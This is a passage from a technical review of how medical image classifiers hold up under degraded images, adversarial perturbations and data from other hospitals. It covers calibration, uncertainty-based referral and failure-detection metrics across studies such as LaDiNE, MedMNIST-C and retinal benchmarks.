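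Weighting cannot correct for a scanner whose images are unlike any calibration case, because p_cal(x) is then zero and the ratio is undefined. Even exact weights fail if the scanner's images don't show small nodules, because this changes p(y|x). *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) offers procedures for data that break these assumptions, but coverage may fall short by an amount that depends on how far the distributions differ. Where weighting does work, it restores only average coverage, as *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) points out.

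Local recalibration is simpler because it doesn't require estimating weights. The hospital labels some of its own cases, computes their scores and sets a new threshold. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage on slides from two unfamiliar clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 of their images. These images were small patches from a collection of only 50 slides across five clinics, so calibration and test patches must often have come from the same slide. A guarantee about the next patient requires calibration cases from separate patients, and multiple patches from one patient don't count as separate cases.

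Recalibration does not make the model more accurate either. If the model can barely separate sick from healthy patients on the new scanner, the correct threshold will put both diagnoses in most prediction sets. Mehrtens and colleagues note a debate over whether a large number of new labels would be better used to improve the classifier than to recalibrate it. A hospital could divide its labeled cases between the two uses, as Shanmugam and colleagues did, as long as no case is used for both.

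## Results on artificially degraded images

A common way to test robustness is to train a model on clean images and then degrade the test images. Researchers add noise or blur, or lower the contrast or resolution, each at a set strength, and measure how far accuracy and calibration fall. The patients and their diagnoses stay the same, so only the degradation can explain a fall. When the test images come from another hospital, image quality is rarely the only possible explanation.

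### LaDiNE under noise, low resolution and low contrast

Shen and colleagues tested LaDiNE, their ensemble of five label-diffusion models, on two yes-or-no tasks. The first was detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays (5,670 training and 700 test images). The second was telling malignant from benign lesions on skin photographs from the ISIC collection (7,605 training and 1,960 test images). About half the test images in each task showed disease, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They trained LaDiNE and 14 other methods from scratch and averaged the results over three runs.

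They damaged the test images in three ways. For noise, they added a random value to each pixel x:

x' = x + s · ε

where ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution and s is 0.5 or 1. For low contrast, they moved each pixel towards the image's average x̄:

x' = r(x − x̄) + x̄, with r = 0.7

For low resolution, they shrank each image by a factor of four and enlarged it again.

On clean X-rays, every method exceeded 99% accuracy. On clean skin photographs, LaDiNE scored 94.18%, slightly below the 95.02% of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. The table gives accuracies (%) on degraded images for LaDiNE and six other methods, with noise at its stronger setting. DTT is an ensemble of convolutional networks, and DeiT-B and ViT-B are transformers.

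| Method | X-ray: noise | X-ray: low resolution | X-ray: low contrast | Skin: noise | Skin: low resolution | Skin: low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaDiNE | 66.33 | 98.90 | 97.86 | 69.93 | 91.17 | 93.14 |
| DTT | 62.90 | 97.71 | 95.14 | 50.02 | 92.52 | 91.85 |
| DeiT-B | 57.57 | 94.43 | 99.57 | 64.69 | 87.75 | 92.54 |
| CARD | 57.79 | 94.86 | 97.95 | 55.41 | 90.20 | 91.80 |
| ViT-B | 57.76 | 94.71 | 97.14 | 55.42 | 89.72 | 91.58 |
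| ResNet-50 | 50.38 | 50.00 | 99.86 | 54.34 | 80.48 | 92.42 |
| Deep ensemble | 50.00 | 83.86 | 92.71 | 50.00 | 88.32 | 91.09 |

LaDiNE did best under heavy noise in both tasks, though it still misdiagnosed almost a third of patients. It beat DeiT-B, the best rival on skin photographs, by 5.2 points, or about 100 of the 1,960 images. On X-rays it beat DTT by 3.4 points, or 24 images, but this lead is less secure because LaDiNE's own score had a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. At half the noise strength, the leads shrink to 1.8 points on X-rays (78.33% against 76.57%) and 1.1 points on skin photographs (73.16% against 72.06%). Both are well within the closest rivals' variation between runs, so the evidence for LaDiNE is weaker at this noise level.

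Six other methods beat LaDiNE on low-contrast X-rays, led by ResNet-50 with 99.86%. DTT and one other method beat it on low-resolution skin photographs. The contrast test was also easy, because ordinary preprocessing could remove the problem for any model. Subtracting each image's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same numbers with or without the contrast change, apart from rounding.

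Some models failed by giving everyone the same diagnosis. ResNet-50 called nearly every heavily noisy X-ray healthy. EfficientNetV2-L, another convolutional network, scored 48.98% (exactly 960 out of 1,960) on noisy skin photographs in every run, which suggests the same kind of failure.

### How much of the diagnosis survives

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the stronger noise has a standard deviation equal to the whole range. Shen and colleagues say that healthy and tuberculous lungs are hard to tell apart at this level. This makes their assumption of covariate shift doubtful, because noise that hides signs of disease changes p(y|x). When those signs are hidden, no model can be both as confident and as accurate as before.

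The highest accuracy a model could reach on these images is unknown. The paper reports no readings by radiologists, so 66% could be close to that limit or far below it. There is some reason to think a model could do better. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging a block of 10 by 10 pixels cuts its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. A large shadow in the lung would survive this averaging, but fine texture would not. Smoothing each image before classifying it might therefore help an ordinary network considerably. The comparison includes neither this baseline nor a network trained on noisy images, which a hospital that expected noise could easily provide.

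### Calibration on damaged images

Under the stronger noise, LaDiNE's expected calibration error (ECE) on X-rays was 0.1960. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 86% and its accuracy 66%. Its confidence fell much less than its accuracy.

The deep ensemble had the lowest ECE of all methods on noisy skin photographs, but its accuracy was 50%, so the low ECE is not a reason to prefer it. The paper's text compares this 50% with 73.16% for LaDiNE, but its results table lists that figure under milder noise. LaDiNE's accuracy at the matching noise level was 69.93%, which does not change the conclusion. On noisy X-rays, LaDiNE had a lower ECE and higher accuracy than the deep ensemble.

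Calibration also worsens with image damage in other medical tests. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, applied 15 kinds of damage at five strengths to HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin photographs in seven classes. The damage included general faults such as noise and blur, as well as dark corners and stray lettering like those seen on real dermatology images. The ECE rose with the error rate for all four types of network. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, kept the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy.

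On everyday photographs, by contrast, the same researchers found that recent networks were underconfident when the images were clean, and that their ECE fell as the damage got worse. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094 on clean photographs, which puts its average confidence at about 77% if it was underconfident throughout. Damage lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed. The networks lost this advantage when Hekler and colleagues trained them further on skin photographs. The team suspects that the advantage came from extensive earlier training on images similar to the everyday photographs.

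For the same reason, correcting a model's underconfidence on clean images can worsen its calibration on degraded ones. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another recent network, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth, because the corrected model no longer had the underconfidence that had offset the effect of the damage. LaDiNE's constant ι carries a similar risk.

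Wu and Gao tested their logit-based diffusion model on HAM10000 and on APTOS2019, a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage. They call its accuracy competitive, so the gains they claim are mainly in calibration and robustness. This is plausible because their method changes how the model handles probabilities. Their results can't be compared directly with those published for LaDiNE, because the two papers use different images and different numbers of diagnoses.

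### Whether the uncertainty scores find the errors

Shen and colleagues also checked whether LaDiNE's candidates disagreed more when its answer was wrong. They used two measures of spread, the prediction interval width (CPIW) and the normalised variance (CNPV), on X-rays with the stronger noise:

| Class | Answer | CPIW | CNPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | correct | 0.4330 | 0.2520 |
| Tuberculosis | incorrect | 0.8600 | 0.7196 |
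| Healthy | correct | 0.9998 | 0.9112 |
| Healthy | incorrect | 0.9997 | 0.8940 |

For tuberculosis, CPIW and CNPV are both much higher on average for wrong answers, as they should be. For the healthy class, neither score separates right answers from wrong ones, and CNPV is slightly higher for correct answers. CPIW had little room to differ because it was already close to its ceiling of about 1, but CNPV still had room.

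Shen and colleagues consider the high scores for the healthy class appropriate, because the noise makes these cases hard and a clinician should review them. This is partly reasonable, since low scores on images that the model often gets wrong would be worse. But if nearly every "healthy" answer gets a high score, nearly all of them go to a clinician, and the score doesn't help the clinician decide which to read first. In screening, where most people are healthy, the model could then handle few cases on its own.

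The stated confidence seems too high to give the same warning. If the candidates lie near 0 or 1, a CNPV of 0.91 means they split about 65 to 35. LaDiNE's conversion formula, with its X-ray setting, turns that split into a confidence of about 85%. This is a rough calculation from an average, but the model's overall accuracy of 66% is much closer to 65% than to 85%. A clinician who saw only the confidence would probably trust these answers too much.

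The paper doesn't report error rates at different referral thresholds or the number of answers in each row, so the benefit for tuberculosis is also hard to state in practical terms. It reports the scores for only one kind of damage at one strength, and it gives no scores from an ordinary network for comparison.

### Which parts of LaDiNE helped

To see what LaDiNE's early-block features and diffusion models each contribute, the researchers removed or replaced them and repeated the X-ray test, again with the stronger noise:

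| Version | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, noisy | ECE, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early features, no diffusion | 99.71% | 0.3614 | 62.29% | 0.3732 |
| Early features, Gaussian distribution instead of diffusion | 98.86% | 0.2331 | 61.43% | 0.2485 |
| Diffusion, guided by the transformer's final logits | 99.77% | 0.0031 | 57.42% | 0.2273 |
| Complete LaDiNE | 99.90% | 0.0030 | 66.33% | 0.1960 |

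The early features improved accuracy under noise more than diffusion did. Replacing them with the transformer's final logits lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, while removing diffusion lowered it by 4.0. CARD, the older label-diffusion method, was almost exactly as accurate as ViT-B under the stronger noise (57.79% versus 57.76% on X-rays and 55.41% versus 55.42% on skin photographs), so label diffusion on its own seems to have added nothing there. The four points it added to LaDiNE may be real, but the table gives no spread between runs for the reduced versions. All four versions combine five members, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the ensemble.

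The ablated version's ECE of 0.3614 on clean images must come from severe underconfidence, although the paper discusses the calibration figures as a matter of overconfidence. This version is right on 99.71% of clean images, and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so it can be overconfident by at most 0.3 percentage points. Its average confidence must be about 64%. It uses unadjusted softmax probabilities, while the complete LaDiNE has a constant chosen to minimize ECE. Temperature scaling might have removed most of the difference on clean images, so the ablation is weak evidence that diffusion itself improves calibration.

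### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack computes a change to an image that is too small to notice and makes a model give the wrong answer. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇_x ℓ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The one-step attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, and Shen and colleagues set ε to 0.03. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps, keeping each pixel within ε of its original value, and AutoPGD also adjusts the step size. The table shows accuracies (%) after the one-step attack and after AutoPGD. SEViT is an earlier method that also uses a transformer's intermediate blocks.

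| Method | X-ray: one step | X-ray: AutoPGD | Skin: one step | Skin: AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46.72 | 0.00 | 55.32 | 0.00 |
| ViT-B | 15.38 | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| SEViT | 85.90 | 94.24 | 54.15 | 57.30 |
| LaDiNE | 94.86 | 96.05 | 60.15 | 61.30 |

These results look excellent for LaDiNE, but the attacks on it did not target the whole system. The researchers computed each attack from the gradient of the backbone network, which is the entire model for ViT-B but only the transformer for LaDiNE. LaDiNE never uses that transformer's final prediction.

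This seems to matter, because LaDiNE and SEViT do better against AutoPGD than against the one-step attack, even though AutoPGD is the stronger attack and drives ViT-B's accuracy to zero. This is probably because AutoPGD fits its changes more closely to the transformer's last layers, which matter less to these two methods. An attacker who knew the whole of LaDiNE could compute gradients through the mapping networks and the diffusion steps, averaging over many random draws. That would take much more computing, and LaDiNE's accuracy against such an attack is unknown. The table shows resistance to attacks designed for another model, which is useful but much easier to achieve than resistance to attacks designed for the model being tested.

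A faulty scanner does not search for the most harmful change, so the worst case may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, propose measuring how often random changes cause an error. For an image x with diagnosis y, they define

R(x, γ) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random change δ no larger than γ

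If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 randomly changed copies of a slide, R is about 0.9. A worst-case test would count the same slide as a failure.

On PathMNIST, a collection of bowel-tissue images in nine classes, ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly, but its average robustness (R) was only 40.20% under motion blur, 66.03% under defocus and 77.03% under changes in colour saturation. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly more robust to motion blur, at 40.74%. R depends on the range of changes researchers choose to sample, so these robustness figures apply to a particular set of simulated faults and don't measure the risk in a particular laboratory.

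### Damage that resembles medical faults

Adding the same noise to every kind of image is convenient but often unrealistic. *MedMNIST-C* covers 12 collections and nine types of imaging, each with its own list of faults at five strengths. Tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, ultrasound images get speckle, and skin photographs get the dark corners of a dermatoscope. The networks in this test started from weights trained on everyday photographs. Their average balanced accuracies were:

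| Network | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |

VGG16 was the best network on clean images but lost more than twice as many points as ViT-B when images were degraded. ViT-B's advantage was largest for noise and for digital faults such as compression. This fits the X-ray results of Shen and colleagues, in which transformers were generally more robust to noise than convolutional networks. However, transformers do not always do better, since the convolutional network ConvNeXt did best on degraded photographs of skin in tests by Hekler and colleagues. These networks differ in both design and pretraining, and neither comparison separates the effects of the two.

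*MedMNIST-C* also shows how much a result depends on whether the model was trained on the test damage. A ResNet-18 without augmentation had an average AUROC of 84.1% on the damaged images. Training on the same types of damage raised it by 9.2 points. When the researchers trained on some families of damage and tested on others, the gain was 4.0 points, barely more than the 3.9 from RandAugment. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from training on the same damage used in the test. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their test damage out of training.

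Several benchmarks from 2026 extend the approach. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) takes small models trained on little data and tests them on images with noise, blur, compression and missing patches. It reports the best overall results for its own compact transformer, although TransMIL did better on bowel tissue. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) uses images with faults suited to each image type to test segmentation models and models that answer questions about images or write reports. Such tests are still rare for question-answering and report-writing models.

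*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) examines features instead of diagnoses. It applies seven simulated faults at five settings to brain scans and compares the outputs of five pre-trained networks. One of its measures is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). With X for the features of the clean scans and Y for those of the damaged ones, each with its average subtracted,

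CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not change when all the features are multiplied by a constant. A second measure, RankMe, estimates how many independent directions the features use, so it can detect a network that gives nearly the same output for every scan. The Euclidean distance that Shen and colleagues used to justify LaDiNE's early blocks changes with the scale of the features and cannot detect such a network. RankMe and the first measure can supplement accuracy tests but not replace them.

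### Choosing strengths and weighing faults

How well a model appears to perform depends largely on how strongly the images are degraded, and researchers choose very different strengths. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tests whether an ensemble's uncertainty responds when the quality of brain-tumour scans drops. Its noise has a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of the variation in brightness within the brain. Relative to the variation in the image, the stronger noise in the LaDiNE test is at least five times the highest of these levels, on either of the usual pixel scales. The brain-tumour study also blurs the scans, adds uneven brightness and changes the brightness scale nonlinearly, giving 12 conditions in all, tested on 271 patients. The researchers limited the strengths by looking at sample images, so the damage looks believable but is not tied to measurements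 from real scanners. They describe the test as a controlled proxy for a change in acquisition, not a substitute for testing on unseen groups of patients.

A robustness score should also account for how common each fault is. *MedMNIST-C* averages over five strengths of damage, which treats them all as equally likely. Suppose 5% of a hospital's X-rays were as noisy as the worst in the LaDiNE test and the rest were clean. ViT-B would be right on 97.7% of all X-rays and LaDiNE on 98.2%. If half were that noisy, the figures would be 78.8% and 83.1%. At a hospital where low contrast was the usual fault, ResNet-50 would beat LaDiNE by two percentage points. Tests on artificially degraded images can measure accuracy for each fault, but the hospital's own images are needed to estimate how common each fault is.

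## Results on real images from other hospitals, scanners and countries

*External validation* means testing a finished model on images from a hospital or population that had no part in building it. These images vary in ways and combinations that occur in practice, which artificially degraded images may not. If performance drops, the cause is hard to identify because the scanner, patients and labelling may all differ at once. In the tests below, researchers ran models on stored images, so no patient's care depended on the output.

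### How far accuracy falls

Many new models have never been tested this way. *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of models that screen for weak bones on scans taken for other reasons. The review states that only 36% of the studies included external validation, but its table marks 24 of the 57 (42%) as having done so. The table lists a single centre for eight of those 24, which may have used a public collection from elsewhere or another group of patients at the same hospital. Only 16 studies (28%) are marked as having both external validation and more than one centre.

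These figures cover only papers that introduce a model. The reviewers excluded 38 papers for applying existing tools instead of developing new ones, and some of those may report the independent tests that the original papers lacked.

AUROCs in the 57 studies ranged from 0.630 to 1.000, and smaller and single-centre studies tended to report higher values. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overestimation. Their method of selecting AUROCs probably contributes to the pattern. Unless a paper named a main model, they used the external AUROC if the study had one and an internal value otherwise, so the values for single-centre studies were more often internal. The pattern is still consistent with internal results overstating performance, but it doesn't show how much any one model's AUROC would drop on external images.

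In *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that lung imaging models usually lose about 5 to 10 AUROC points between centres, so a model that scores 0.90 at the centre where it was developed might score 0.80 to 0.85 elsewhere. This range is a rough guide, because the paper is a narrative review that did not formally assess study quality. The review also describes an exception, EAGLE, which predicts from ordinary stained slides whether a lung tumour carries a mutation in the EGFR gene. EAGLE was trained on more than 5,000 digitised biopsies and had an AUROC of about 0.85 on internal slides and 0.87 on external ones. A varied training set may explain this result, or the external patients' tumours may have been easier to classify.

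Foundation models train on very large image collections, which should in principle cover more scanners. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (2026) tests ten of them on tissue slides in two ways. One test mixes slides from all centres and scanners before the split, so every source in the test set also appears in training. The other holds out whole sources. On the SemiCOL collection, where the task was to detect whether a slide contained tumour, performance stayed high on held-out sources. On BEETLE, where the task was to classify small patches into several tissue types, performance clearly fell on held-out sources, a drop that the mixed test did not show.

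Robustness also varied by model. Virchow2 and UNI2-h were the most robust, while Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most performance. A whole-slide decision may still be correct if a few patches are misread, whereas a patch-level test counts each error. But the two collections also differ in tissue and number of classes, so the benchmark doesn't test this explanation on its own.

### Two retinal studies with different results

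A loss of accuracy does less harm if the model's uncertainty rises on the images it gets wrong, because a clinician can then read those images. Two studies from Oxford tested this on photographs of the retina. For *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), Filos, Farquhar and colleagues used 35,126 photographs to train networks to detect sight-threatening damage from diabetes, keeping a fifth for validation. They tested the networks on photographs taken in India with different equipment. They then removed the images the networks were most uncertain about, as if referring those patients to a doctor, and measured performance on the rest.

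Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, repeated the experiment with networks about ten times as large. They describe the training photographs as coming from the United States, and they tested the networks on 2,929 Indian photographs. They compared 12 methods, including plain networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Another method, *mean-field variational inference*, learns an average and a spread for each weight in the network and draws new weights for every answer. The table gives the accuracies (%) on the Indian photographs for the five methods in both studies.

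| Method | Filos: all images | Filos: surest 50% | Band: all images | Band: surest 50% | Band: surest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.5 | 77.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.6 | 84.1 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.8 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 79.4 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 77.2 | 81.1 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

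When each method was scored only on the half of the images it was most certain about, the plain network came last in both studies. The ensemble of dropout networks fell from first in the earlier study to fourth in the later one, while mean-field variational inference rose from fourth to second. In the later study, scoring only this half instead of all the images raised variational inference's score by eight points and the dropout ensemble's by 0.4.

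The dropout comparison by Filos and colleagues is unusually clean because the first two rows use the same trained networks and differ only in whether dropout stayed on during testing. Leaving it on raised accuracy by 6.6 points on the half of the images the networks were most certain about. With the larger networks, the difference between the two rows was 0.5 points.

The deep ensemble was the most consistent method. On the half of the images with the lowest estimated uncertainty, it beat the plain network by 6.8 points in one study and 4.8 in the other. Some of this lead comes from better diagnosis rather than better uncertainty estimates, since the ensemble was already ahead by 2.3 and 1.3 points before any images were referred.

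Referral worked well on photographs from the American collection. The dropout ensemble of Band and colleagues scored 91.6% on all images and 98.4% on the 30% it was most certain about, and it was the best of the 12 methods at every level of referral. A developer with only those photographs would have chosen this ensemble, but referral would have improved its score by only a tenth of a percentage point in India. Variational inference was much more useful in India, but it had one of the lowest AUROCs on the American photographs (83.3%).

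Even the deep ensemble made many of its errors with high confidence. A rough calculation from the averages in the table suggests that it was wrong on 17% of the least certain 50% of the Indian images, 4% of the next 20% and 10% of the most certain 30%. A clinic that referred the least certain 70% of images to a doctor would still have accepted about 87 wrong answers among the remaining 879. A stricter threshold for accepting answers would not have been safer than a looser one.

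Band and colleagues reach the harsher conclusion that, for most methods, referring the Indian images by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. They base this on the AUROC for the images that remain after referral. When 70% of images were referred, AUROC fell for ten of the 12 methods, from 94.2% to 67.4% for the deep ensemble and from 92.2% to 55.4% for the plain network. But accuracy rose for 11 of the 12, though by only 0.1 points for one of them, whereas random referral would leave accuracy unchanged on average.

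Accuracy and AUROC can disagree because referral changes the mix of patients. Suppose a network reports low uncertainty for 1,000 images, gives nearly all of them a low probability of disease, and 900 of the patients are healthy. Its accuracy is 90%, yet its AUROC may be close to 50% because it hardly ranks the 100 sick patients above the others. In a clinic, using the uncertainty score for referral removes some errors, but among the cases that nobody rereads, the predicted probabilities may do little to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

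Before any referral, the AUROC was falsely reassuring. The deep ensemble had a higher AUROC on the Indian images than on the American ones (94.2% against 90.3%) but lower accuracy (87.5% against 90.3%). The British National Health Service requires at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity from automated systems of this kind. Only the dropout methods met both minimums on the American images, while nearly all methods met them on the Indian images. The researchers found that a different share of sick patients did not explain the higher AUROC, and they suggest demographics or the type of camera as possible causes.

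It is unclear why the two studies disagree about dropout. The later study used larger networks and prepared the images differently, smoothing them with a local blur. The 2019 study gave the rarer diagnosis extra weight in training. No experiment varied these factors one at a time.

The larger networks' uncertainty did help in a separate test, where Band and colleagues trained on photographs with at most moderate disease and tested on 3,524 with severe disease. Accuracy rose steadily as more cases were referred to a doctor, and with Monte Carlo dropout it reached 100% once about half were referred. More severe disease looks like a stronger version of what the networks had learned, which makes it a smaller change than a new country and camera.

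### Whether elaborate scores beat plain confidence

Both teams studied a single task, retinal photographs, and concentrated on methods that sample or combine networks. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six image collections, from chest X-rays to breast ultrasound. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks with dropout throughout and left it on at test time only for the dropout score. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat plain softmax confidence. Ensembles made fewer errors than single networks but were not consistently better at detecting the remaining errors.

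That result mostly concerns familiar images. The exception among the six collections is PathMNIST, whose training and test images of bowel tissue come from different clinical centres. All the scores were still of some use, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection for separating right answers from wrong ones.

This AUROC does not measure how many errors a model makes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue for the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which reflects both the number of errors and the ability to flag them. With the images sorted from most to least confident, the AURC is the average of the error rates on the first image, the first two, the first three and so on. For example, a model that gets one of four images wrong has an accuracy of 75%. If the error has the third-highest confidence, the rates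 are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. If the error has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52.

Jaeger and colleagues used one medical collection, CAMELYON-17-Wilds, which contains images of lymph-node tissue, and tested models on a hospital absent from training. An overlapping team extended the method to four biomedical tasks in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023). For chest X-rays, they pooled three public collections, limited to the diagnoses all three share, and held out two of the collections, one at a time. For skin lesions, they held out images from a New York cancer centre or a Barcelona hospital, and for cell microscopy, ten of 51 imaging batches. The table gives the AURC in per cent, where lower is better.

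| Images and network | Plain confidence: familiar | Plain confidence: new source | Dropout: familiar | Dropout: new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Bungert) | 15.3 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 22.1 |
| Skin lesions (Bungert) | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Cell microscopy (Bungert) | 13.3 | 32.4 | 12.6 | 31.8 |
| Lymph nodes, convolutional network (Jaeger) | 1.0 | 14.3 | 0.7 | 15.1 |
| Lymph nodes, transformer (Jaeger) | 0.01 | 6.3 | 0.01 | 30.4 |

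The AURC is worse at the new source in every row. Because it depends on both how many errors a model makes and how well it flags them, the table doesn't show how much of the decline comes from extra errors and how much from poorer flagging. The AURC does describe the rate of wrong answers that would go unflagged in a clinic at a typical threshold.

Dropout improved slightly on plain confidence for X-rays and microscopy. For skin lesions, the reported figures are identical. For the tissue transformer, dropout made no visible difference on familiar slides, but at the new hospital its AURC was almost five times that of plain confidence. Results for the convolutional tissue network also varied a lot between training runs, so the team averaged ten runs.

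Scores designed to detect errors did not solve the problem. One variant of Deep Gamblers, a method that changes the training loss, cut the AURC on familiar lymph-node slides to 0.4%, less than half the figure for plain confidence. On slides from the new hospital, however, its AURC was 27.3%, compared with 14.3% for plain confidence. ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict when the first is right, beat plain confidence on the new hospital's slides with an AURC of 13.2%, but on microscopy images from new batches its AURC was 61.9%, compared with 32.4% for plain confidence.

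Bungert and colleagues found such reversals even within one task. A method by DeVries and Taylor, which trains the network to output its own confidence, outperformed all the other scores when New York was the unfamiliar site but fell behind when Barcelona was. Dropout improved results on artificially brightened X-rays and worsened them on artificially darkened ones. An average over several sites can therefore hide a score's poor performance at one of them.

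Unfamiliar lesion types were also a harder test than new hospitals. When the researchers held out particular types, such as actinic keratosis, plain confidence on skin lesions had an AURC of 49.3%, so roughly half the answers it accepted were wrong. The 0.80% for new hospitals may make plain confidence look better than it is if most of the lesions are benign, because a model that answers "benign" every time would then rarely be wrong.

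These comparisons also test the idea that disagreement between sampled answers reflects gaps in what the model has learned, and so should be most useful on unfamiliar images. Jaeger and colleagues looked for this pattern across all their collections and did not find it. For the convolutional network at the new hospital, disagreement between dropout samples had a worse AURC (16.4%) than the average entropy of the individual samples (15.1%), which is supposed to measure ambiguity. Labeling an uncertainty score "epistemic" is therefore no evidence that it will respond to a new scanner.

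Rounding may have made plain confidence look worse in some earlier comparisons. A very confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and images with the same rounded value can no longer be ranked. On one collection of everyday photographs, storing numbers at the usual 32-bit precision instead of 64-bit lowered a transformer's AUROC for error detection from 94.9% to 85.9%. Developers can easily avoid this by using 64-bit precision or applying temperature scaling before the softmax.

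These results do not count against deep ensembles. Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Bungert and colleagues included them, and the retinal studies moderately favour them. The better-supported reason to use an ensemble is that it makes fewer errors.

### Endoscopy images sorted by resolution

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested an ensemble's entropy on images from inside the gut and the throat. The researchers trained the ensemble's five networks to separate abnormal from normal findings in 6,746 gut images. When they split the images at random, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.994. When they instead trained on the 837 images that shared the most common size in pixels and tested on the other 5,909, the AUROC fell to 0.723 and sensitivity fell from 0.945 to 0.417.

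The researchers had no information about devices, so they used image size as a proxy for a change of equipment. Image size may also correlate with the part of the gut shown or the type of disease. They call the split a stress test, not a substitute for validation at several centres.

The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. The random split left about 5,400 images for training and validation, more than six times as many as the resolution split. The researchers argue that a shortage of training data alone would not have worsened both calibration and sensitivity. This is not very convincing, because a network trained on few images is often both less accurate and overconfident. Training on 837 randomly chosen images would have separated the effect of having less training data from the effect of the change in resolution. The random split may also be too easy. The collection doesn't record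 which images belong to the same patient, so images from one examination could be in both the training and test sets.

Abstaining on the less certain images raised accuracy from 68.3% on all 5,909 test images to 85.2% on the quarter with the lowest entropy. But nearly all the errors in that quarter were missed disease. Sensitivity was 0.611 and specificity 0.985, which with the stated accuracy works out to roughly 200 missed abnormalities and 14 false alarms among 1,477 images. About 18% of the confident "normal" answers were therefore wrong. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues write that abstention reliably picks out confident normal cases. That seems too strong a claim for a screening tool, even though they add that the other three-quarters of images must go to an expert.

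On the throat images, there were no errors among the quarter of patients with the most certain predictions. That quarter was about 18 of the 73 people tested, and a true error rate of 15% would still produce no errors in 18 patients about one time in 20.

The ensemble's entropy was barely better than a single network's confidence. Averaged over all thresholds, accuracy on the gut images that remained was 78.6% with entropy and 77.9% with confidence. With only two diagnoses, entropy depends only on the larger of the two averaged probabilities and falls as it rises, so sorting by entropy gives exactly the same order as sorting by the ensemble's averaged confidence. The gain of 0.7 points therefore comes from averaging five networks. The researchers present entropy as carrying information about the model's own ignorance that a single network cannot supply, but this cannot be right for the ordering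 of images when there are only two diagnoses. Entropy and plain confidence also have identical scores in the two-diagnosis tasks of Bungert and colleagues, because both give the same order.

### What labelled images from the new site can repair

In the same endoscopy study, the expected calibration error rose from 0.015 on the random split to 0.172 on the unfamiliar image sizes. The researchers then fitted a temperature on 30% of the unfamiliar images, about 1,770, and tested on the rest. Over 20 random divisions, the error fell to 0.039 on average. The networks had become overconfident enough that the fitted temperature was about 3, which lowers a stated probability of 95% to 73%.

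Isotonic regression, which replaces the single constant with a flexible rising curve, reached 0.025 but varied more with the choice of calibration images. Both methods made the probabilities better calibrated, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.72, so the ensemble was as poor as before at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

Conformal prediction does not make a model more accurate either, even when recalibration restores coverage, as it did on the tissue slides that Mehrtens and colleagues studied. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues left conformal methods for future work.

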